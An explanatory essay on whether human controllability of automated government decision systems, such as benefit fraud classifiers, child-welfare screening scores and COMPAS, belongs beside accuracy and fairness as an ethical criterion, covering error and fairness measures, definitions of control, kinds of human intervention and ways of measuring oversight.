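# Human controllability of automated systems as an ethical criterion alongside accuracy and fairness

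## Automated decisions and the two usual tests, accuracy and fairness

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, which defendant waits for trial at home, or which family gets a visit from a social worker. People who evaluate such systems mostly ask how often the system is right and whether it treats groups of people alike. Lawmakers and ethicists have also become interested in controllability, usually under the name of human oversight. A system is controllable if people can observe what it is doing and intervene to change its behaviour or output. Whether controllability belongs beside accuracy and fairness as an ethical criterion depends partly on how much those two already cover.

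### What the systems do and why agencies want them

The software need not be sophisticated, and it need not have the last word. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which tells federal departments when the Canadian rules apply to them, counts any system that assists or replaces human judgment in an administrative decision. A program that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer is inside the scope. So is one that only summarises a client's details for the officer who decides. A program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation plainly sets that age is outside, since it replaces no one's judgment. (The Canadian net is wide. A summary can shape a decision a great deal or hardly at all.)

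Benefits offices are among the main users of automated decisions. In Britain, new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses these requests for fraud risk before DWP pays any money. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024 to 2025. By comparison, Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the model's direct yield at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that the model flagged and a human agent then rejected.

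The best-known example in child welfare is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate, and the tool gives them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be in foster care within two years of an investigation. Judges in many American courts see a similar score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

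Agencies buy automated decision systems partly to save money and time. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, also points to an old discomfort with the discretion of judges, police officers and social workers. Officials with discretion can fit a decision to the person in front of them, but they can also be arbitrary or prejudiced, so an agency may hope that software will predict better and treat like cases alike. In *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, an article carried by the US National Criminal Justice Association, Allegheny's human services director Erin Dalton argued that nobody should have to make some 15,000 child welfare decisions a year on very imperfect information. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a review of 200 government projects, found the same mixture of motives. About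 six in ten projects aimed to automate, streamline or tailor a process or service, and nearly half aimed to improve decisions or forecasts. The OECD warns against generalising from its sample, so these shares are a rough guide at most.

### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a benefits agency handles 10,000 claims, 500 of them from people who are not entitled to the money. Its system stops 800 claims, 400 correctly and 400 wrongly, and misses the other 100 ineligible claims.

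| Invented example | System stops the claim | System pays the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims | 400 (correct) | 100 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Eligible claims | 400 (false positives) | 9,100 (correct) | 9,500 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%. A false positive is an eligible claim that the system stops, and the false positive rate is the share of eligible claims that are stopped, here 400 of 9,500, or about 4.2%. A false negative is an ineligible claim that gets through, and the false negative rate is the share of ineligible claims that get through, here 100 of 500, or 20%. The positive predictive value, which is the share of stopped claims that are ineligible, also matters to anyone who has to act on a stop. Here it is 400 of 800, or 50%, so half of the stopped claims come from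 people who are entitled to the money.

The 95% sounds better than it is. If the agency switched the system off and paid everybody, it would still make 500 errors and be 95% accurate. In *Algorithms and values in justice and security*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2020) use a similar example from the data scientist Colleen McCue, in which a program meant to predict whether a robbery will escalate into an assault always answers no. The program could be right 95% of the time and still be useless.

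Compared with paying everybody, the invented system catches 400 ineligible claims but wrongly stops 400 eligible ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. Accuracy weights them equally, though few people would. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates in which missing a future offender counts from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. When a family needs a payment for rent, wrongly stopping it might well be worse than paying an ineligible claim.

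### Fairness between groups, and why its measures conflict

In this example, the 10,000 claimants fall into two groups of 5,000, each with 250 ineligible claims, 200 right stops, 200 wrong stops and 50 misses. Group fairness measures compare such figures across groups that differ by race, sex, age or a similar trait. A common one, equal error rates, requires the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups. The agency's system passes this test and also predictive parity, which requires stops to be right equally often in both groups.

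It can pass both only because the two groups have the same base rate, the share of ineligible claims. Change the example for a moment, so that one group has 200 ineligible claims and the other 300. If the error rates stay equal, a stop is right about 44% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second. Suppose the agency instead adjusts the system until a stop is right half the time in both groups, and still misses a fifth of ineligible claims in each. Then the false positive rates separate, to 3.3% and 5.1%. Chouldechova gives the relation behind this, with p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

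FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV is the same in both groups and p is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same.

Chouldechova studied a real dispute of this kind. COMPAS is a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high score was correct equally often for both groups. The Florida data supported both claims. In that data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that with such a gap, a score with equal predictive value for both groups must have unequal error rates.

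Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. First, scores should match actual rates in each group, so that, for example, about 30% of people with a score of 30% turn out positive. Second, people who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups. Third, so should people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. This is true whether a machine or a panel of officials assigns the scores.

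The practical importance of this conflict between fairness measures is less clear. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers accepted small gaps instead of requiring exact equality, and found many models that nearly satisfied measures that are incompatible in theory. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that near-equality on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so much depends on how large a gap people are willing to call small.

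Even when two groups have equal base rates, no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that if the groups' data differ in any way, a system that passes every item on the list still fails some criterion that is not on it. In the invented agency, eligible people in both groups face the same risk of a wrong stop, but the sums at stake could be twice as large in one group. Allowing no difference at all is a severe standard, and not every difference is an injustice. Still, passing one measure is evidence about that measure and not much more. Somebody has to choose which measures count, and Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the choice is political because each measure favours somebody's interests. Judges and parole officers want to know how often a high score is right, while defendants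 want to know how likely they are to be mislabelled.

### The 400 wrong stops

Two agencies could run this system on the same claims. In the first, a caseworker can see why the system stopped a claim, ring the claimant, look at a payslip and release the money that afternoon. In the second, the caseworker's screen shows the word "stopped" and offers no way to change it, and the claimant's letter has no number to call. The two agencies have the same accuracy, the same error rates and the same equality between groups, because these figures compare the system's output with the truth and don't depend on what anyone can do next. The 400 people whose claims were wrongly stopped may care mostly about the difference between the agencies.

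Measuring decisions after caseworkers have finished with them would probably make the first agency look better, provided that its staff released mostly the right claims. The figures would still not show whether a claimant got a reason or a hearing, or whether anyone could change the rule that will produce the same wrong stops next month.

The fairness test doesn't help here because it only compares groups. Two hundred wrong stops in each group would count as equal treatment, and so would two thousand. The computer scientist Narayanan (2025) makes this point about COMPAS in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* If ProPublica had found no racial gap, would it be just to hold people in jail based on a risk score they can hardly understand or challenge? One can object that the state treats defendants unequally, or that it fails to give any of them what it owes them all. Narayanan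 thinks the first kind of objection has crowded out the second.

Narayanan's main example of the damage is from the Netherlands, where in the 2010s the authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud. He writes that such accusations often rest on flawed data and leave the accused no opportunity to appeal. The scandal led the prime minister and the whole cabinet to resign. In Allegheny County, according to reporting carried by the Pulitzer Center, families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores, so they could not tell what part the tool had played in their case. According to Narayanan, agencies repair statistical gaps more readily than they add appeals because appeals take staff, and agencies automated largely to save on staff.

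The power to intervene seems to be part of fairness in the ordinary sense of the word, in which a trial without a defence is unfair. Narayanan wants to treat fairness as a property of the whole institution that decides, including its officials and procedures. But the fairness that agencies test for is nearly always comparative and statistical, and even if a wider notion included the power to intervene, someone would still have to work out what that power is and how much it is worth. Some official assessments already go beyond the statistics. DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis* considers the advances model's group figures alongside its performance, the risk of fraud and "operational safeguards".

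The idea of a separate requirement is not new. In April 2019 an expert group convened by the European Commission published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which lists seven requirements. Human agency and oversight come first. Accuracy is part of the second requirement, technical robustness and safety, and fairness is part of the fifth, alongside diversity and non-discrimination. The order need not be a ranking. The separate listing is more significant, because it treats oversight as something a system could lack while being accurate and fair. A list alone does not explain why an item is on it, though, and there could be more than one kind of reason.

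### Three ways a property can matter

A property has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. A smoke alarm, for example, is worth having because it saves lives, and if something cheaper saved as many, nothing would be lost by replacing the alarm. A property has final value if it is good for its own sake, as many people think friendship is. Losing it is a real loss even when everything else turns out equally well, although a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for it. A moral constraint is a condition that an action or a system must meet to be permissible at all, so a gain elsewhere does not make up for a breach. For example, a court that refuses to hear confessions extracted by torture excludes them regardless of how reliable they are.

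Hayes and colleagues use accuracy in policing to show that one property can matter in more than one of these ways. Someone who judges by consequences will value accuracy because it helps detect crimes and avoid harmful mistakes. Someone who starts from duties may instead tie it to the duty to treat each person as innocent until there is sufficient proof of guilt, which still applies when a cruder method would catch more offenders.

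If the caseworker's power to release a stopped claim is a constraint, the agency may not run the system without it, whatever the error rates. One possible ground for that view is legitimacy, meaning a decision-maker's standing to make a decision, as distinct from the quality of the decision. If the power has final value, an agency without it treats its claimants worse even when it pays the same people, but a big enough fall in wrong stops might still justify that choice. If the power is only a means to correct payments, its value is an empirical question that depends on how many of the 400 wrong stops she corrects and how much harm she does by releasing some of the 400 claims that the system was right to stop. On that view, an agency that scored its system for accuracy and then again for control would be counting the same benefit twice.

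## What it means for people to be able to control a system

In the first of the two agencies, the caseworker can release a wrongly stopped claim the same afternoon, but she can't change the rule that stopped it or switch the system off. Whether the system is controllable depends on which of these powers control requires, and on whether she must hold them all herself. Engineers have defined control more exactly than ethicists have, so their definitions are a good place to start, though they leave out some of what matters to claimants.

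### The standards bodies' definition

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) published the technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. It defines controllability as a property "which allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". To be controllable, a system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The state can involve internal settings or only what is visible from outside, such as a claim being on hold.

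The second agency's system meets the first condition crudely, by showing the word "stopped", but it fails the second. Another system might have the opposite fault, with a release button that works perfectly but no list of the claims the software has stopped, so nobody knows when to press it.

In the specification, a *control point* is any part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a physical switch or a software function. The *span of control* is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. In the first agency, the caseworker might be able to use the release button and edit the claimant's income, but not change the threshold for stopping a claim. Some control points are ordinary functions that nobody designed for control. For example, if there is no release button but the caseworker can get the claim paid by entering it again with the right income,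 the claim entry function is a control point.

A *transfer of control* happens when one controller gives up a set of control points and another takes them over, which does not by itself change any decision. The *cost of control* includes the time, energy and other resources an intervention uses, and its side effects, some of which may be irreversible. A caseworker who must spend three hours filling in forms to release a claim has the same formal power as a colleague who can do it with one click, but she will surely use it less.

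Finally, a system is in an *out of control state* if it is unsafe and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because a connection has failed. ISO/IEC describe a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. The system has failed to work as specified, but it isn't necessarily in an unsafe state. A system could therefore wrongly refuse thousands of people without ever being out of control. This definition is reasonable as long as nobody takes controllability in this sense as evidence that the refusals are right.

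The ISO/IEC definition allows the controller to be a human or "another external agent". A program that halts an automated system whenever that system stops more than 100 claims in an hour would qualify. ISO/IEC treat controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so a system can be controllable without people overseeing it. The ethical question, however, concerns control by people. A monitoring program can be part of that control if people choose its limits and can change them.

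### Steering a payment and a debt

Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer systems, has a more demanding definition. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some choice of inputs will bring it to any target state in a finite time. A system with nothing but an off switch accepts an instruction, but it would normally fail this test. (Whether anyone can work out what state the system is in is a separate property, observability. The two conditions in the technical specification cover some of each.)

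Suppose a benefits system keeps two numbers for each claimant. The first is the payment decision, meaning how many pounds above or below her normal award the agency pays her this month. The second is the debt record, meaning how many pounds she supposedly owes. A caseworker can raise or lower the payment but has no way to edit the debt. If x stands for the pair of numbers and u for the caseworker's input, then

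x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The matrix A describes how the two numbers change from one month to the next without any input, and B describes which of them the input acts on. Here B is (1, 0) because the input acts on the payment but not the debt. If both numbers stay the same until somebody changes them, A is the identity matrix, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged.

The test for controllability is to put B and AB side by side in a matrix and find its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. B shows what an input changes first, and AB shows what the same input has changed a month later. The system has two numbers to steer, so it is controllable exactly when the rank is 2. Here AB equals B, so both columns are (1, 0) and the rank is 1. If the system has wrongly recorded a debt of £600, the caseworker can see it and can pay the claimant as much or as little as she likes,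 but she can't remove the debt, even with better training or more time.

Now suppose that the decision feeds into the record. Each pound above the normal award adds a pound to the debt in the following month, and each pound below it takes a pound off. The rows of A are then (1, 0) and (1, 1), and AB is (1, 1). The columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) are independent, so the rank is 2 and the caseworker can clear the debt:

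| Month | Payment above or below the award | Recorded debt | Caseworker's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £600 | −£600 |
| 1 | −£600 | £600 | +£600 |
| 2 | £0 | £0 | none |

The system has reached the target state, but the claimant has gone a month with £600 less than her award, to pay off a debt she never owed. The test doesn't cover whether such a cut is lawful or bearable, or even whether the award is as large as £600. It would be much better to give a second control point, acting directly on the debt record, to the caseworker, who could then delete the false debt in one step and leave the payment alone.

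Perrier (2021), in *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability*, allows for this kind of complaint. The paper uses four headings to judge algorithms ethically. Computability is about whether a procedure can settle the ethical question at all, complexity about how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, and consistency about whether the algorithm's methods and outcomes agree with each other. For controllability, Perrier adopts the definition from control theory but calls it "Kalman filtering", which is a method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. Perrier also adds an ethical condition that both the controls and the states the system passes through on the way to the target should be acceptable. Clearing the debt by docking £600 meets neither requirement.

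Perrier sorts controls by when they act. Before processing, designers can remove a protected attribute such as race from the data. This can make the system less accurate, and a neural network may reconstruct the attribute from correlated features. During processing, designers can build a fairness condition into the quantity the model learns to minimise. Afterwards, they can adjust the outputs, although Perrier asks whether that is right when the process that produced them was ethical.

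The analogy with steering gets weaker as systems get more complicated. Perrier lists four difficulties: inputs may combine in non-linear ways, random steps may make a run impossible to repeat, a few simple controls may not be enough for a complex system, and the best available control may only bring the system close to the desired state. The rank test, in the simple form used above, needs a linear system with known matrices, which no one can write down for a large neural network. ISO/IEC concede that designers of deep learning systems can't list every possible state in advance.

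A more basic limitation is that control theory takes the target as given. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a teacher or a political party can be in control without any of the physical interventions that engineers have in mind. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a caseworker who could move both numbers anywhere would still have little control of her own if her manager told her which claims to release, because she would be reliably achieving goals that the manager had set.

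### Gates and switches

In the equation, a month in which the caseworker does nothing is a month with an input of zero, but in a real agency it matters a great deal what happens when she does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) build their account of human involvement in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* on this point. They call a person a gate if she must act before a decision is issued, and a switch if she can stop or change a decision that is otherwise issued automatically. They offer this distinction as a clearer meaning for "in the loop" and "on the loop", which people in different disciplines use for quite different arrangements. The hotline staff in Allegheny County are gates, since the tool only advises them, while the caseworker in the first agency is a switch, because the system stops claims without her having to act.

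On a well-known scale of automation, a level 5 computer acts only if a human approves, while a level 6 computer acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind between these adjacent levels. If nobody responds, the computer acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

The same person can be a gate for one process and a switch for another. If an agency's system pays claims automatically but needs an official's signature to refuse one, that official is a gate for refusals and perhaps a switch for payments. Someone whose signature is required is a gate even if she has never withheld it.

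Switches also differ in timing. A *synchronous* switch can act before a decision takes effect, however much time passes, so an official who reviews last night's decisions in the morning before the agency sends them out still counts. An *asynchronous* switch uses later logs or audits to change how the system treats future cases. An *anticipatory* switch sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on how it behaves. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in an autonomous car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Only a synchronous switch can change the decision at hand, so a later audit is little help to a claimant who urgently needs money.

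A gate doesn't necessarily give people more control than a switch. Nothing can happen without the person acting as a gate, but she may approve every output without judging any of them. Baum and Laux don't consider such a person an overseer, because an overseer has to be prepared and positioned to monitor the system and to intervene in a way that substantially reduces its risks. They think a good switch may protect people better, and they interpret Article 14 of the EU's AI Act accordingly. Control is nominal when people have the power to intervene on paper but can't in practice use it to change outcomes for the better. This can happen with both gates and switches.

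*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements for effective oversight from earlier work. The system must give the overseer causal power, which is the means to intervene, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk. These two are close to the conditions in the technical specification. The overseer must bring self-control, which a drunk or exhausted official lacks, and fitting intentions, meaning the motivation to do the job properly. An exhausted caseworker may therefore fail to control a controllable system, and redesigning her screen will probably not fix the problem.

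A subtler problem is that the overseer may have learnt to judge cases the way the system does. Baum and Laux imagine a clinician overseeing an early-warning system in intensive care who, after long use, assesses danger to patients as the system's models do. Even when she overrides the system, she relies partly on its way of assessing risk. A caseworker who learnt what fraud looks like from the system's own flags could be in the same position, with all the controls she needed but less independent judgment about when to use them. Baum and Laux also worry about a person who acts as a gate in a process and must oversee that same process, and one of their remedies is a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation.

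### Overriding, correcting and shutting down

A person who intervenes may be doing one of three quite different things.

| Act | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Override | One output, such as the stop on this claim | The rule that produced it, and the other claims the rule has stopped |
| Correction | The system's rules, data or settings, and so its later outputs | Past decisions, unless someone reopens them |
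| Shutdown | The system produces no further outputs | Past decisions, and the need to decide new claims somehow |

If many of the 400 wrong stops happen because the software reads some people's monthly pay as weekly pay, the caseworker can override the stops one at a time, but she will have to do it again next month. Correcting the rule avoids this repeated work, but a mistake in the correction could produce wrong decisions across thousands of claims, whereas a mistaken override affects one. The correction also does nothing for people the old rule has already treated wrongly. If the software recorded a debt for some of them, somebody still has to find and remove those records.

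*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns these tasks to different layers of oversight. Its main example is a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a report that the tool got wrong. In the systemic layer, people review many cases together and recalibrate, redesign or retrain the tool. In the compliance layer, officers enforce rules and contracts, and may order retraining based on patients' reports. When a pattern of errors appears, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and inform the vendor.

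People who oversee a system at different levels need to share what they know. A radiologist sees errors one by one and may not realise that they form a pattern, while the people who study aggregate figures may not know why the tool misread a particular scan. An override helps the patient, and if someone records it and passes it on, it also serves as evidence for correcting the tool. Caseworkers at an agency that doesn't collect overrides can go on correcting the same fault for years.

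People can hold the power to shut a system down, in one sense the ultimate form of control, and still be unable to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses much larger risks than wrong benefit decisions, notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down yet have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. An agency that has dismissed its human assessors is in roughly that position. The invented agency from the earlier example has a fallback, because it could pay everybody for a few weeks while someone repairs the fault. An agency that decides which children to visit would have a harder time finding a safe default.

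Partial shutdown is often more useful than full shutdown. The clinical lead in the hospital example suspends the tool only for some conditions, so patients with other conditions keep whatever benefit it brings. She can do this only if the designers built a control point for it. With a single off switch, she would have to decide whether each local fault justified stopping the whole service, and she may reasonably conclude each time that it didn't.

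### Who holds the powers

People can have more or less control over a system in several ways. A person has more control if the system does what she wants or instructs, if she understands it, if she can monitor it, if she can intervene often, easily and precisely, and if she can change it or stop it altogether. The first of these conditions is close to what philosophers of moral responsibility call tracking. Her control is also more robust if she would keep it in a wider range of circumstances. For example, a caseworker's control is fragile if she can check every decision on a quiet day but has to approve them unchecked in the rush before Christmas.

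One person rarely has all these dimensions of control. The caseworker can usually monitor individual claims and may be able to override them. She is the only one in the chain who knows that the payslip on her desk contradicts the system. Her managers choose the thresholds and decide whether to use the software at all, but they may see claims only as monthly totals.

The vendor may understand the software best and may be the only party able to retrain it. Baum and Laux, who use the EU law terms "provider" for the vendor and "deployer" for the agency, describe the agency's cycle of configuring, using and inspecting a system as taking place within the vendor's longer cycle of maintenance and updates. An agency may be free to adjust the settings it has but unable to choose which settings exist. If its contract allows only the vendor to change the model, a manager who has found the fault with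 weekly pay can do little more than report it and wait, or stop using the system.

The person affected seldom has any of these powers. She can supply information, and sometimes she can change the decision by changing her circumstances. Computer scientists call the second of these recourse, and some have designed tools that list the changes a person would have to make to get a different result. Lyons, Velloso and Miller explain in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) that recourse assumes the original decision was correct. It could help an applicant who really does have too many debts to qualify for a loan, but it's the wrong remedy for a claimant who has been wrongly told she owes a debt.

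Voters and legislators can, in principle, abolish the whole programme, rewrite the entitlement rules or forbid the software, but they can't quickly release a single payment. Their control is indirect and slow, and it depends on whether anyone tells them what the system is doing.

It is therefore not very informative to hear that humans are in control of a system. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. An agency that acquires a finer set of controls over its claimants' payments may leave the claimants with less control over their own lives. (Whether control is a good thing for whoever has it is a further question.)

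Control over a system can reasonably be divided among people. Few people would want every caseworker to rewrite the rules of a national benefit. Division becomes a problem when the person who can see a fault can neither act on it nor reach someone who can. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the loop can fail even when each part works well. Giving the same power to two people is also risky. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found that the system had two official overseers, each of whom might leave the job to the other.

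### Hard cases: transparency, contestability and accountability

Controllability often appears in lists with transparency, contestability and accountability. These properties support one another in a well-run agency, but where an agency is run less well, a system can have some of them without the others.

A system can be almost completely transparent even when nobody can control its decisions. Suppose an agency publishes its source code and sends each claimant a clear, complete account of how the system reached its decision. Every night the system cuts some people's payments, and no official can stop or change a cut. A claimant can find the line where the calculation goes wrong, and the caseworker who answers the phone can agree with her, but neither could correct the error even with a better explanation.

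A neural network that nobody can explain is still controllable to a degree if anyone on duty can halt it and a rule sends each halted claim to a human assessor. ISO/IEC suggest that controllability can be especially important where the underlying technique can't offer full explainability. The controller has to see the system's state, but not necessarily the reasons for its output. For example, a caseworker can compare the output with a payslip and notice that it is wrong without knowing why.

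What she doesn't understand still limits her control. She can halt the system or override an output, but to correct the system, she or someone she can call on must know what to change. If she doesn't know which kinds of claims it tends to get wrong, she may also halt it at the wrong times. So good control usually requires some transparency, and how much depends on the act. Shutting a system down takes less understanding than overriding it well, and correcting it takes the most.

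Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reconsidered. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people should have an efficient process for challenging the use or output of an algorithm that affects them. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published responses that touched on contestability to learn what organisations and individuals in Australia understood by it. Respondents mostly pictured the procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as internal review, an ombudsman or a court. For these to work, a person has to know that a decision has been made, get enough of an explanation to have grounds for objecting, and find a clear route to someone who will reconsider it.

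Suppose a claimant does all this and wins. The agency pays her but leaves the rule as it was, so next month the system stops the claims of everyone else with the same kind of payslip, and possibly hers again. The decision was contestable, but her challenge led to an override without a correction. Some respondents in Lyons and colleagues' study wanted people to be able to challenge a system's design, training data and decision rules as well as its outputs, but several doubted that individuals could manage it, given how complex and opaque many systems are. Discrimination is especially hard to spot from a single case. Respondents proposed class actions, audits and independent oversight, and one, the Future AI Forum at KPMG, objected that the burden of contesting shouldn't fall on victims alone.

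Appeals still matter. An agency could be able to override, correct or stop its software at will, yet give claimants no way to report that something is wrong. For those claimants, the system might be no better than one that nobody could control. But contestability does depend on somebody having control. If a tribunal finds that the £600 debt is false, but the system is the one in which no input reaches the debt record, the claimant will still have the debt.

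Accountability means that someone has to answer for a decision, by explaining it and, where appropriate, facing consequences. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University, in a submission that Lyons and colleagues quote, argued that transparency, explainability and contestability matter only to the extent that they contribute to accountability. Some cases count against extending this argument to controllability. If several administrators can change any record through a shared login that leaves no trace, they have a great deal of control over the system, but nobody can establish who used it. The Dutch cabinet's resignation over the welfare scandal was a form of accountability, but it did not by itself clear anyone of a false accusation. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to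 do so. When the caseworker in the first agency releases a payment on the afternoon it was due, she helps the claimant even if no one ever has to account for the stop.

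## How human control can be measured

A caseworker at a benefits agency may review every stopped claim without ever changing a payment. Her presence shows only that someone has the job of intervening, and her control could still be nominal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. To measure that impact, the agency has to know what would have happened without the caseworker and whether her changes were improvements.

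Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of testing oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. In the second, an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs and override them correctly. The checklist takes few resources, but overseers could pass every item and still approve every output. The empirical test needs people who know how to run such studies, and it may need repeating whenever the software or the staff change.

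### Three teams and 800 stopped claims

The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that overseers change, is the easiest number to collect because the agency can get it from its logs. In the invented agency, the system stops 800 claims, 400 of them wrongly, and pays 100 ineligible claims, making 500 errors before human review. Suppose three teams each review the same 800 stopped claims.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
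|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stops reversed (of 400) | 240 | 160 | 60 |
| Right stops reversed (of 400) | 80 | 160 | 100 |
| Override rate | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of wrong stops reversed | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| Share of right stops reversed | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Total errors after review | 340 | 500 | 540 |

Team A leaves 160 wrong stops in place and adds 80 wrong payments to the 100 that the system had already made, for a total of 340 errors. Team B has the same override rate, but it fixes 160 errors and creates 160 new ones, which is the expected result of choosing its 320 reversals at random. Team C creates more errors than it fixes.

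A manager who saw only the override rates would think A and B equally good. Setting a target override rate wouldn't help her much either. If she told Team C to reach 40% and it did so by reversing another 160 stops at random, its errors would fall only from 540 to about 530.

The override rate misleads because it mixes two rates that ought to be kept apart, the share of wrong outputs that overseers reverse (H) and the share of right outputs that they reverse (F). If w is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong, then

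override rate = w × H + (1 − w) × F

For Team A this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4. A low override rate can mean that overseers miss most errors, or that there are few errors to find. If only 1% of the stops were wrong, a perfect team would have an override rate of 1%.

H and F are the hit rate and false alarm rate of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. It separates an overseer's sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her response bias, meaning how ready she is to intervene at all. In the standard version, the evidence of error in each case follows one bell curve for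 wrong outputs and another of the same width for right outputs. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity is about 1.1 for Team A, zero for Team B and −0.4 for Team C. The usual measure of bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is higher for people who are more reluctant to intervene. It is 0.29 for Team A, 0.25 for Team B and 0.86 for Team C. Teams A and B are therefore about equally ready to intervene and differ almost entirely in how well they tell the cases apart, so urging Team B to intervene more would be pointless. Team C's negative sensitivity is more surprising, because a team with no information should score around zero. Perhaps Team C trusts tidy paperwork, which dishonest claimants take care to provide.

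Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, say that an overseer must have the relevant information available, notice it, and interpret it correctly. A low d′ doesn't show which of these conditions is unmet. For example, training a caseworker to read payslips won't help if the payslip never appears on her screen.

(An agency that thought wrong stops much worse than wrong payments might be quite pleased with Team B, which got 160 eligible people their money.)

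### Time, reach, reversibility and cost

Team A's 240 good reversals would be worth much less if the money took six weeks to arrive. The agency should therefore measure the time from the system's output until the intervention takes effect, which can be much longer than the time the caseworker spends on the file. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor was supposed to comment on at least five conversations a week. A log of their comments would have shown steady activity, even though their combined feedback went into the assistant only once during the study and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

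Reach is the range of control points that overseers can use. The three teams see only stopped claims, so even a perfect team would miss the 100 wrong payments. To measure reach, an auditor could list the outputs, records and settings that affect claimants, and mark which the overseer can change herself, which she can get somebody else to change, and which nobody can change. The caseworker who could adjust a payment but not the false £600 debt would score one out of two. Trivial settings can easily inflate a raw count, so the auditor would have to give more weight to the controls that prevent serious harm.

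Reversing a wrong stop can undo only some of its consequences. Back pay restores the money but not a tenancy that the claimant has lost in the meantime. A simple way to account for this is to set a deadline after which a reversal no longer prevents the main harm, and to count only the reversals that take effect before it. If 150 of Team A's 240 good reversals take effect before the rent is due, the team has reversed 60% of the wrong stops but only 37.5% in time.

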